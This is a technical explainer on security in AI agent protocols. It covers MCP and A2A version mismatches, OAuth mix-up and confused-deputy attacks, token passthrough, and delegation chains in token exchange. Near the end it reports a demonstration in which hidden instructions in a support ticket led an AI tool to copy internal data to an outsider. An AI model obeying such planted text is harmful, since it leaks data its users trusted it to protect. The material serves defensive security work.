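The specification recommends, but does not require ("SHOULD"), that an intermediary enforcing rules based on the copied headers first check the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. It should reject the request if the version is missing or predates the comparison rule. Körbächer urges companies to add this check immediately, because without it a client using the November 2025 version could bypass a gateway's rules. He also suggests a gentler option of sending older requests through a path that still inspects the body.

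In Körbächer's sample gateway configuration, the version check covers only the route for European regions. Other requests go to a default route without the check, so a company adapting the sample would need to protect both routes. He also warns that a rule about a region named São Paulo would silently fail unless the gateway decoded the header first, because the name contains a non-ASCII character.

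The version number also appears in both the header and the body, so it can cause the same kind of disagreement. The July 2026 specification requires servers to reject a conflict. Earlier specifications put the version number in an opening handshake, and he-yufeng, a contributor to MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK), proposed a fix that would make the server reject a handshake with two conflicting version numbers. This is a small but direct example of the problem in agent software, because the JSON was valid and the only open issue was which version number the server should use.

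### SDKs that do not yet agree

Most developers use an SDK rather than implement MCP themselves, so the SDK's defaults determine which rules their software follows. Issue 2715 in the Python SDK's repository, titled *SEP-2243*, reports that tests of a C++ SDK revealed a problem with the reference client in MCP's official conformance suite. The client, built with the TypeScript SDK, did not send the required headers, so a server that followed the rules would have rejected its requests.

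The Python client did not send the headers either. vidigoat (2026) proposed a change on 30 May to add them, and the issue was still open in early June. The new specification had not yet taken effect, so the missing headers did not break the rules then in force. A server that enforced the new rules would have refused requests from these clients, which is a safe failure. These refusals would also have made strict servers unpopular, and similar pressure helped keep the Amazon load balancer lenient.

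The SDKs changed substantially in the summer. According to Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2*, version 2 of the Python SDK uses the July 2026 protocol by default and still serves older clients. Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK keeps using the 2025 protocol unless a developer turns on the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0*, a compatibility page checked on 31 July, also describes the two defaults as opposites.

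Two developers can therefore install the newest official SDKs, keep the default settings, and build clients that follow different rules. A gateway that rejects every older request will reject the TypeScript client, even though that client is new and working correctly. A gateway that accepts the client must inspect the request body to apply its own rules safely. Cloudflare tells developers how to run separate routes for old and new MCP requests and to remove the old route once clients have moved. Operators must protect both routes for as long as they run both.

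The error code for a mismatch, HeaderMismatch, also changed from −32001 in the proposal to −32020 in the final specification. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, each implementation can still define the numbers from −32000 to −32019 for itself, so the old code could have meant different things in different SDKs. The new code is in a range reserved for the specification. In late August, Körbächer found the old code still in the C# SDK's documentation and in parts of the proposal.

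A server that sends the wrong error number still refuses the request, so the mismatch does no immediate harm. After a HeaderMismatch, a client should fetch the tool's current description and try again. If it gets status 400 without an error it recognizes, it should instead conclude that the server is old and fall back to the earlier protocol. A client that knows only one of the two numbers could therefore mistake a mismatch for an old server. If the server also supports the earlier protocol, the client may then continue under rules that do not require the comparison.

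### When agents use different versions of A2A

A2A changed its message format between version 0.3 and version 1.0, so two agents can disagree because one of them is older. In version 0.3, a field called `kind` told the reader what type of content followed. A short text message looked like this:

`{"role": "user", "parts": [{"kind": "text", "text": "Find a hotel"}]}`

In version 1.0, the same message looks like this:

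`{"role": "ROLE_USER", "parts": [{"text": "Find a hotel"}]}`

Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol removed the `kind` field, so the reader now identifies the content by checking which field is present. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists many other changes. For example, the state of a finished task changed from `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, and the agent's web address moved to a different part of the agent card. A program written for one version can parse the other version's JSON without an error and still fail to find what it needs.

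*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tested the possible combinations using the official Python SDK. Version 1.0 servers have an optional compatibility mode for older clients, so there were six combinations in all:

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Works |
| 0.3 | 1.0, compatibility off | Fails when the client reads the agent card |
| 0.3 | 1.0, compatibility on | Works |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Works, because the client's SDK translates |
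| 1.0 | 1.0, compatibility off | Works |
| 1.0 | 1.0, compatibility on | Works |

The one failure was safe because the old client stopped with an error before sending a task. It had looked for the server's address in its former place and did not find it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a different error for this combination, in which the server refuses the unsupported version. Either way, the developer learns that something is wrong. But compatibility mode is off by default, so a company that upgrades a server without changing its settings will lock out every older client.

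The test shows that messages can get through, but not that they always keep their meaning. The server's agent returned the same greeting whatever the client asked, so it would have given the right answer even if the SDK had garbled the question. The test also used the Python SDK at both ends, so it could not reveal disagreements between SDKs.

### Failures without an error

Other A2A software can fail less safely. protoLabs AI warns that the main loop in A2A's JavaScript SDK sorts incoming updates by their `kind` field and silently skips any that lack it. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification removed that field, so a client that still uses the old loop would ignore updates in the new format. The JavaScript SDK did not reach a stable 1.0 release until 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. During those months, a Python agent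 could be using the new format while many JavaScript clients expected the old one.

Servers can also assign different A2A versions to the same request. A client should state the version in the `A2A-Version` header. Ghumare explains that if the header is missing, the server should assume 0.3. The Rust library *adk-server 0.8.3* does so. Another Rust library, *turul-a2a 0.1.7*, assumes 1.0 if the request uses one of the new method names, since a new name suggests a new client. The two libraries therefore assign different versions to a request that has a new method name but no version header.

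A missing header can also keep an intermediary from translating a request. MuleSoft offers a gateway component that translates version 1.0 requests for version 0.3 servers. It translates only requests whose header gives the version as 1.0 and passes all others through unchanged. If a 1.0 client omits the header, the 0.3 server receives the request in the 1.0 format.

The list of changes in *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* calls a progress update `taskStatusUpdate`, but Ghumare's example calls it `statusUpdate`. Version 0.3 had a separate `kind` field to identify the update, but version 1.0 uses only the name, so a client that expects one name may not recognize an update sent under the other.

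Old copies of agent cards can prolong the confusion. When a company registers an agent with Google's Gemini Enterprise, the platform stores its own copy of the card. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* advises companies to update that copy after they turn on compatibility mode. Otherwise, the copy still describes the server as it was before the upgrade.

Version 1.0 makes some mistakes easier to notice. An agent must now answer with either a single message or a task followed by updates. If it mixes the two, the server reports an error, whereas in version 0.3 the server accepted the mixture. The stricter rule broke some existing agents, but developers could see the errors.

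These failures cause lost or rejected messages, not forged ones, but they can still affect users. Suppose a travel assistant asks another company's agent to book a hotel, and the assistant's client skips the update confirming the booking. The assistant cannot tell whether the hotel is booked or the other agent is still working. It can request the task's current state, but the name of that request has also changed, from `tasks/get` to `GetTask`.

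## How does OAuth mistake one party for another?

The last section covered components that parsed the same request differently. OAuth more often fails when every component parses each message correctly but they attribute it to different parties. An OAuth login consists of several messages among four parties, and no party sees all of them. The login is safe only if each message is bound to the right user, program and service.

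### The authorization-code flow

Suppose a user wants her travel assistant to read her calendar without learning her password. OAuth gives each party a role:

- The user owns the calendar.
- The client is the program that wants access, here the assistant.
- The authorization server is the login service that asks for her consent and issues access tokens.
- The resource server is the calendar service, which accepts those tokens.

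The usual procedure, called the authorization-code flow, has five steps:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with its own client ID and a redirect URI, the address to which the browser should return.
2. The user logs in and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect URI with an authorization code, a short-lived value that should work only once.
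4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token.
5. The assistant presents the token with each request to the calendar service.

The code passes through the browser, where an attacker may be able to intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless on its own. The client generates a secret, sends a hash of it in step 1 and reveals the secret in step 4. The client can also send a random `state` value in step 1 and check that the same value comes back in step 3, which confirms that the response belongs to a login the client started.

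But the assistant can't use either value to check which authorization server sent the code, and the calendar service can't use either to check that the token was meant for it. Each gap has led to a known attack.

### Codes from the wrong authorization server

An assistant that connects to many services deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) showed how such an attacker could use what is known as a mix-up attack to obtain an authorization code issued by an honest server.

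In the original version, the user chooses to connect her calendar, but an attacker on her network alters that first request, so the client records the attacker's server as her choice. The attacker then steers her browser to the calendar company's real login page. Once she approves, the parties have different views of the same login:

| Party | Its view of the login | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| User | She is connecting her calendar to the assistant | Yes |
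| Calendar company's authorization server | A client it knows asked for access, and the user agreed | Yes |
| Assistant | The code came from the attacker's server | No |

The assistant therefore sends the code to the attacker's server to exchange it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the assistant sends the PKCE secret along with the code. The attacker can now impersonate the user, even though every message was well formed and the calendar company's server worked correctly.

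Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which the attacker runs one of the authorization servers that a client uses and does not need to control the network.

Fett and colleagues found the attack while building a formal model of OAuth. They traced it to a logical flaw in the protocol, so careful programming alone would not have prevented it. After adding fixes to the model, they proved that OAuth met their definitions of authorization, authentication and session integrity, assuming developers follow the recommended security practices. The proof does not cover OpenID Connect, which adds features of its own.

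The fix is for the authorization server to identify itself. *RFC 9207*, a 2022 standard by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, defines a parameter called `iss`, for "issuer", which the server adds to its response in step 3. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, and compares it with `iss` before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the assistant has recorded the attacker's server as the issuer but receives the calendar company's name, so it stops.

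The `iss` value has no signature of its own. WorkOS considers this acceptable because an attacker who could alter the response in transit would already have the authorization code and would not need a mix-up attack. WorkOS also reports that many OAuth client libraries still do not check `iss` by default.

### Tokens at the wrong service

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Suppose the calendar service and a restaurant-review service both accept tokens from the same authorization server. The user lets her assistant connect to the review service, and the assistant sends it a token. If the review service is dishonest, it can present that token to the calendar service.

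The token is genuine, but the user approved it only for restaurant reviews. The calendar service can detect this only if the token specifies its audience.

The standard *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) lets a client state where it intends to use a token. The client adds a `resource` parameter to its request, and the authorization server can then restrict the token to that service. An earlier draft, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, 2019), explains that bearer tokens are safe only if each is valid at a specific resource and for a specific scope of access.

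This repair works only if the client names the service, the authorization server writes that name into the token, and the service refuses tokens that name another. The authorization server's part is the hardest to check. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft extension, points out that a server may ignore the name the client sent and issue an unrestricted token, and that RFC 8707 gives the client no standard way to find out. Under the draft, the server would confirm in its reply which resources it accepted.

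### The 2025 security advice

Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, also known as RFC 9700, set out the current general advice on OAuth. Several of their rules concern binding:

- A client that uses more than one authorization server must defend against mix-up, preferably by checking `iss`.
- An authorization server must compare redirect URIs exactly, with a narrow exception for port numbers on the user's own computer.
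- Clients that cannot keep a long-term secret, such as desktop programs, must use PKCE.
- Access tokens should be valid at one resource server or, if that is impractical, at a small set of them.
- Tokens should also be tied to a cryptographic key held by the client, so that a thief cannot use a stolen copy.

RFC 9700 also deprecates older forms of OAuth, including one in which the user gives her password to the client.

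*Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) found binding failures on integration platforms, which link a user's accounts at many apps to combine services such as email, file storage and smart-home devices. In ordinary OAuth, a client registers with an authorization server that it trusts. On an integration platform, app developers register their own authorization servers with the platform, often through an open marketplace. An attacker can therefore publish an app to get their own authorization server registered with the platform.

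The study describes two attacks. In cross-app account takeover, a malicious app gets the victim's authorization for a different app on the same platform. In cross-app request forgery, the attacker makes the platform complete an account link that the victim did not request. Of the 18 popular platforms tested, 11 were vulnerable to the first attack and another 5 to the second. The victim had to link an account with a malicious app or, in some cases, only click a prepared link.

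Luo and colleagues attribute both attacks to a lack of "app differentiation": the platforms did not keep different apps' authorizations separate. A platform has to remember which app each linking attempt was for and reject a response that belongs to another app. The researchers reported the flaws and worked with the affected vendors to deploy fixes.

Two of them then helped revise the general advice. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a December 2025 draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, extends RFC 9700 to threats discovered since its publication. The same research group also studied AI agents in *Back to the Future* (Luo, Fung and Bi, 2025), which describes confused deputies that arise between agents, between tools and between users when agent developers leave their OAuth connections to an outside company.

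### How MCP's rules developed

An MCP client resembles an integration platform, because one program connects to many servers run by strangers. The first version of MCP, from November 2024, nevertheless had no authorization rules. It was designed mainly for tools on the user's own computer. Later versions added rules in four steps:

| Version | Main additions | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE | Open access, stolen codes |
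| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, `resource` parameter, audience checks, ban on token passthrough | Tokens used at the wrong service |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents, consent to extra permissions as needed | Clients with false identities, excessive permissions |
| July 2026 | `iss` check, client credentials tied to one authorization server | Mix-up, credentials sent to the wrong authorization server |

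In the March version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the MCP server was usually its own authorization server. A client worked out the login address from the MCP server's address, so a token normally went back to the party that had issued it. The rules did not mention audiences or issuers.

The June version separated the two roles. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, explained that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in. Companies could now use their existing login systems, but one authorization server might serve many MCP servers, which made audience checks much more important. A malicious MCP server could direct clients to a legitimate authorization server, collect the tokens they obtained there and try them on other servers. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) gives this threat as the reason for requiring the `resource` parameter.

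The November version addressed client identity. Developers of MCP clients cannot know in advance which servers their users will choose, so earlier versions recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself with an authorization server and receives a client ID. This process doesn't prove who wrote the program. With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client ID is a web address where the developer publishes the program's name and redirect URIs. The authorization server fetches the document from that address, so an impostor would need to control it.

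However, the document cannot prove the identity of a program that receives authorization codes at a `localhost` address, because another program on the user's computer can claim the same address. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore requires authorization servers to show the user where the code will go, and recommends an extra warning for `localhost` addresses.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated dynamic registration and added the `iss` check. It also required clients to store their credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and to register again if an MCP server switches to a different authorization server. Announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) described mix-up as more prevalent in MCP because one client connects to many servers. By July 2026, MCP had used OAuth for 16 months, and the standard that defines `iss` was more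 than four years old.

### What the issuer check leaves open

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to compare `iss` with the expected issuer whenever it is present, but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If `iss` is missing, the client checks the authorization server's metadata, a published description of its features. The client must reject the response if the metadata advertises `iss`, and otherwise proceeds.

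During a mix-up, though, the client treats the attacker's server as the one it is dealing with, so it consults the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave `iss` out of the list of features. The user is then protected only if the honest authorization server sends `iss`. Otherwise, even a client that follows every rule can give that server's code to the attacker. The specification's maintainers expect to make `iss` compulsory for authorization servers in a later version.

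Comparing issuers' names could itself have caused parser differentials, because many programs treat web addresses as equal if they differ only in capital letters in the host name or a slash at the end. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids clients to ignore such differences in an issuer's name, so two names match only if every character is the same. It is less strict about the `resource` parameter. Servers should accept capital letters in the host name, and clients should normally omit a final slash.

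### Proxies that become confused deputies

Many MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. For example, when a user asks her assistant for her project files, the MCP server fetches them from the company that stores them. The server is then a resource server to the assistant and a client to the storage company.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how such a proxy can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Four conditions have to hold together:

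1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the storage company, whichever assistant is calling.
2. Anyone can register a new client with the proxy.
3. After the user's first approval, the storage company leaves a cookie in her browser and stops asking for consent.
4. The proxy does not ask for consent to each new client itself.

The user first connects her own assistant through the proxy and approves the request. Later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy, with his own address as the redirect URI, and sends the user a link. If she clicks it, the storage company finds the cookie from her earlier approval and skips the consent page. The proxy receives a successful login and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can reach the user's files through the proxy.

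The user never approved the attacker's client, although the storage company is right that she approved the proxy, and the proxy correctly treats her as logged in. The storage company cannot see the attacker's client because every request arrives under the proxy's ID. PKCE does not prevent this, since the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask for the user's consent before sending them to the storage company. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must record which user approved which client. It must also wait until the user has agreed before setting the cookie that marks a login as approved, because otherwise an attacker could skip the consent page.

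A proxy can also return a login to the wrong address. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe seven servers that put the client's return address in the `state` value they sent through the browser and did not check whether anyone had changed it. On one, which managed databases, an attacker could replace the address so that the server sent him a victim's authorization code. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the proxy store the address itself and send only a random reference through the browser.

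### Token passthrough

A proxy needs a credential for the service behind it. The easiest approach is to forward whatever token the assistant sends. This is known as token passthrough, and the MCP specification has forbidden it since June 2025.

In passthrough, the proxy wrongly accepts a token that was not issued for it, and the service behind the proxy may wrongly assume that the proxy has already checked the token. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes several consequences. A thief with a stolen token can use the proxy to extract data. Clients can bypass limits that the proxy was supposed to enforce. The proxy may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source, which makes an attack harder to investigate.

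An MCP server must therefore accept only tokens issued for itself and obtain a separate token for the service behind it. In the storage example, the audience of the assistant's token is the proxy, and the audience of the proxy's own token is the storage company. A thief who steals the assistant's token cannot use it directly at the storage company.

Separate tokens do not fix the consent problem. In the attack on the proxy, the attacker can gain access even when both tokens have the right audience, because the proxy issued the first token to the wrong client.

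### How many servers follow the rules?

Published measurements do not show how many MCP servers follow the July 2026 rules. The best evidence predates them. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 live MCP servers, and published their results in May 2026:

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
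| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without access control is not always dangerous. Most of those in the researchers' random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records. MCP's rules also permit open servers, because authorization remains optional.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let anyone anonymously register a client with any redirect URI. This flaw accounts for much of the headline figure, and it is close to what dynamic registration was designed to allow. An attacker would still have to persuade a user to approve the malicious client.

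Two other results are harder to excuse. 81 servers let a client leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it, and 72 did not show users where the authorization code would go. MCP has required PKCE since its first authorization rules in March 2025. Even a user with a well-written client is at risk if her server does not require PKCE, because an attacker can write the login request himself and leave PKCE out.

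The 119 servers may be less secure than average because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration and that they could test from outside, which excluded 316 servers behind strict company controls. The study's nine types of flaw don't include a missing audience or issuer check, so the study provides no figures on the two failures that the June 2025 and July 2026 versions were written to prevent.

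OAuth servers outside MCP have a poor record too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth login providers in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attacks that removed or weakened PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The studies used different methods, so the gap is only rough evidence that MCP servers do worse.

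The choice of hosting company may matter more than how careful each developer is. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (September 2026) found that every server hosted by Smithery required a login, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere did not. Smithery puts a shared OAuth login in front of every server it hosts, so its customers don't have to build one. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the 35% is a weak estimate because it appears to represent only seven servers.

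Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the rule changes, but does not say how many.

### Did the 2026 version shift the burden to operators?

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP moves security enforcement from the protocol to the developers and companies that run MCP systems. His main example is the removal of sessions. Earlier versions let a server assign a session ID, which the client sent back with every request. A server that needs to keep state between requests now creates a handle, such as the ID of a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary tool argument. Kale warns that an attacker could plant text in a support ticket to steal or insert a handle, which he describes as a valid credential.

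The older rules weaken this argument. Since March 2025, MCP's authorization rules have required clients to send an access token with every request, even within a session, so a server that checked the token once and then trusted the session ID was already breaking them. MCP servers have also had to check a token's audience since June 2025. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts in the release and sees its value in making existing trust relationships explicit and easier to verify. The new `iss` check adds work for developers of clients and authorization servers, but not for operators of MCP servers that leave logins to a third party.

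The current rules forbid servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, so a handle works as a credential only on a server that ignores them. The server should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token and reject the handle if anyone else sends it. A thief who sent another user's handle, such as a basket ID, with his own token would then get an error.

However, Kale is right that handles are more exposed than session IDs. A session ID travelled in a header that the model normally did not see, while a handle appears in the conversation, where planted text may influence what the model does with it. Each developer must now also design handles and tie them to users, but the specification only recommends tying them to users. A developer who skips this step may not notice the problem, since the server works normally for honest users.

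*MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security software vendor Tigera, makes a broader version of the argument. It considers all six authorization changes worthwhile but notes that they concern how a client logs in to a server. Operators still have to identify the calling agent, decide whether to allow each action, track whom the agent acts for, and keep records. This is accurate, but operators already had to do most of that work before July 2026.

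The new design is riskiest for servers that require no login, about two-fifths of those Zhou and colleagues found. These servers cannot tie a handle to a verified user, so anyone who learns the handle can use it. Session IDs on such servers had the same weakness, but an attacker usually could not obtain one by manipulating the model's conversation.

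## When an agent acts for someone, whose authority does it use?

An access token sent to the right service can still misidentify who is acting. If an assistant uses a token that names only its user, the service records the assistant's actions as the user's. The service has no way to identify the user behind the request if the assistant uses its own account.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. With impersonation, an assistant receives a user's rights within a defined context, and a service in that context cannot tell it from the user. With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the user.

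Impersonation is the easier of the two to build because the agent can use the user's own token. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows instructions planted in a web page and exports a customer list. The security log shows an employee running an export that she has permission to run. The agent also holds all her permissions, and the company cannot revoke its access without revoking hers.

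The excess permissions are avoidable because RFC 8693 allows an authorization server to issue an impersonation token that is limited in scope or time, or that works only once. But even a limited token hides the fact that the agent, not the user, is making the request.

Suppose Maria asks her travel assistant to book a hotel. The assistant passes the task to a travel company's hotel agent, which books through a reservation service where Maria's employer has an account. What the reservation service sees depends on how the hotel agent gets access:

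| Hotel agent's method | User the service sees | Program the service sees |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own account | None | Hotel agent |
| Impersonates Maria | Maria | None |
| Acts for Maria by delegation | Maria | Hotel agent, with the assistant listed as an earlier actor |

Maria's employer might let her spend up to 200 euros a night. If the hotel agent sends a request from its own account, the reservation service cannot apply that limit, because the request doesn't show that the agent is acting for Maria. The service can apply the limit if the agent impersonates her, but if the agent then books forty rooms by mistake, the records show that Maria booked them. Only delegation lets the service enforce a rule such as "Maria may book up to 200 euros a night, and only through this agent".

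Gateways sometimes pass on the user's name in a separate header. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, considers this useful for logging but a weak basis for access control unless the receiving server can verify the header cryptographically. Trent also warns that the user's identity usually disappears after two hops, when a service account replaces it. That matches the first row of the table, though Trent gives no measurements.

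### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 lets a program trade one token for another. In Maria's case, an exchange with delegation could run like this:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which identifies Maria, and an `actor_token`, which identifies the assistant. It also names the service it wants to reach, here the hotel agent.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and issues a new one. Its `sub` field names Maria and its `act` field names the assistant.
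3. The assistant calls the hotel agent with the new token.
4. The hotel agent exchanges that token in the same way for one that the reservation service will accept.

After these two exchanges, the token contains:

`{"sub": "maria", "act": {"sub": "hotel-agent", "act": {"sub": "assistant"}}}`

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the reservation service then exchanged this token to call a payment service, its name would become the outermost, and the other two would each move one level deeper. The `sub` field would still name Maria.

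RFC 8693, the OAuth 2.0 token exchange standard, does not guarantee that a new token will name both the agent and the party it acts for. A request with only a `subject_token` can produce only impersonation, and even when the client also sends an `actor_token`, the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating an actor chain across several exchanges. An agent that exchanges its own token twice can also appear in the chain twice, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of the parties.

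A service that receives an intact chain may make little use of it. According to Jones, access decisions must depend only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Under this rule, the reservation service can refuse a request because it distrusts the hotel agent, but not because it distrusts the assistant.

The list of earlier actors can also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth working group's mailing list, describes how an attacker with two or more genuine delegation tokens could combine their steps into a chain that never happened. The steps are plain JSON with no protection of their own. Darinor explains that the authorization server signs the combined token, so its signature is valid. A service that follows the rule about earlier actors would not grant access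 because of a false entry, but an investigator relying on the log could blame the wrong agent.

Different tokens may also identify the agent in different fields. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types. RFC 8693 uses `act`, while one draft that Darinor summarizes puts the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`. A service that checks only `act` could treat a token in the draft's format as Maria's own, while another service would correctly find the agent in `client_id`. This would be a parser differential even though both services parse the JSON without error.

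### Permissions that should only shrink

Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, states the usual rule that delegation "can only narrow authority, never widen it". If Maria may book hotels but not flights, no agent acting for her should be able to book a flight, however many agents the request passes through.

RFC 8693 does not enforce this rule. It suggests limiting a token's scope to reduce abuse, but the authorization server's own policy determines what the new token permits. A careless client can also request too much, because the permissions it requests apply to every service it lists. If an assistant needs to read Maria's calendar and write to the reservation service, but requests "read" and "write" for both at once, it also requests permission to change her calendar.

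The agent protocols solve only part of the problem. South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper published by the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, that MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server but not how the server gets access to the services behind it. A2A outlines how agents should authenticate each other, but South found that how to limit what downstream agents may do remained an open question.

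Some token formats enforce the rule themselves. The holder of a Macaroon or Biscuit token can make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. The assistant could take a token that allows bookings up to 200 euros and give the hotel agent a version that allows only one booking in Bergen. A draft from the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for running software, is more centralized. According to Darinor, a delegation server would enforce the narrowing and sign a receipt at every hop, so that a spliced chain would fail verification.

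Offline narrowing makes it harder to withdraw permission. If Maria cancels her assistant's access, no message automatically reaches an agent that already holds a restricted copy of the token. Token exchange has a similar problem, because under RFC 8693 cancelling the old token need not cancel the new one. South suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows, which limits the damage if the cancellation arrives late. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for quickly telling other services that someone has withdrawn access.

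### Agents that acted for the wrong party

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let AI applications work with its customers' data. On 4 June it found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's information to MCP users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), the exposure was limited to the kinds of projects, tasks and other objects that the MCP user had permission to see. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code.

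TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported that the bug went unfixed for about a month. According to UpGuard, it potentially affected every customer with at least one MCP server user. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) records that Asana notified these customers on 16 June and planned to bring the server back the next day. Customers had to reconnect by hand, and Asana asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. Asana saw no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data.

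The statements that UpGuard quotes do not specify which check failed or which identifier the server trusted. The server may have confused two tenants, or identified them correctly and then fetched the wrong data. The incident shows that an agent connection can break the separation between customers, but not whether a token naming both user and agent would have prevented the failure.

The cause of the ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2025-12420, is much clearer. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Its Virtual Agent interface lets employees send requests from outside programs such as Slack. For each request, ServiceNow had to identify the program that sent it and the employee the program was acting for.

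AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, explains that both checks failed for a group of connections added to support AI agents. The calling program proved its identity with a secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer. It then identified the employee by email address, with no password or second factor. An attacker with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore instruct AI agents as that administrator. Costello showed that an attacker could make one agent, which could create records in any table, set up a new administrator account.

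ServiceNow's A2A interface, which was meant for outside agents, required a login. It reformatted each request and put it in the same queue that Virtual Agent used. But the Virtual Agent interface could reach the same agents without that login, so requiring it on the A2A interface did not protect them.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, gave patches to customers who host their own, and later removed the powerful example agent. It published an advisory in January 2026. TechInformed quotes Costello as saying all customers were at risk because they received that agent by default. But AppOmni's own account lists only certain versions of two applications. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* quotes Costello's estimate that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the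 affected applications.

The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of attacks, and the GCVE vulnerability record also lists exploitation as "none". This is weak reassurance, because Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether someone faked the user's identity. He advised investigators to look for an unfamiliar IP address in the separate transaction logs.

Delegation alone would not have fixed ServiceNow's flaw. A token passed between services can reliably identify Maria only if someone first established that the request came from her. If ServiceNow had trusted the email address and then issued perfect delegation tokens, every service behind it would still have received the administrator's name in `sub`, even though the administrator had not made the request.

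An agent can also do harm when the user and the agent are both correctly identified. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee asked an AI tool to process it. The tool followed the instructions with the employee's permissions and copied internal data into the outsider's ticket. A token naming the employee and the tool would have been accurate, because the employee had started the tool, but it could not have shown that the instructions came from the outsider. Narrower permissions could have limited the damage.

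### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to extend OAuth. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, so that every token names both the user and the agent. McGuinness's draft would standardize how tokens describe the agent. Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to record the chain of actors, which differ in how many actors they disclose and whether the chain can be verified. A full chain helps an investigator, but it also reveals to each service which other agents and companies Maria deals with. Both drafts are individual proposals, which lapse after about six months unless their authors renew them.

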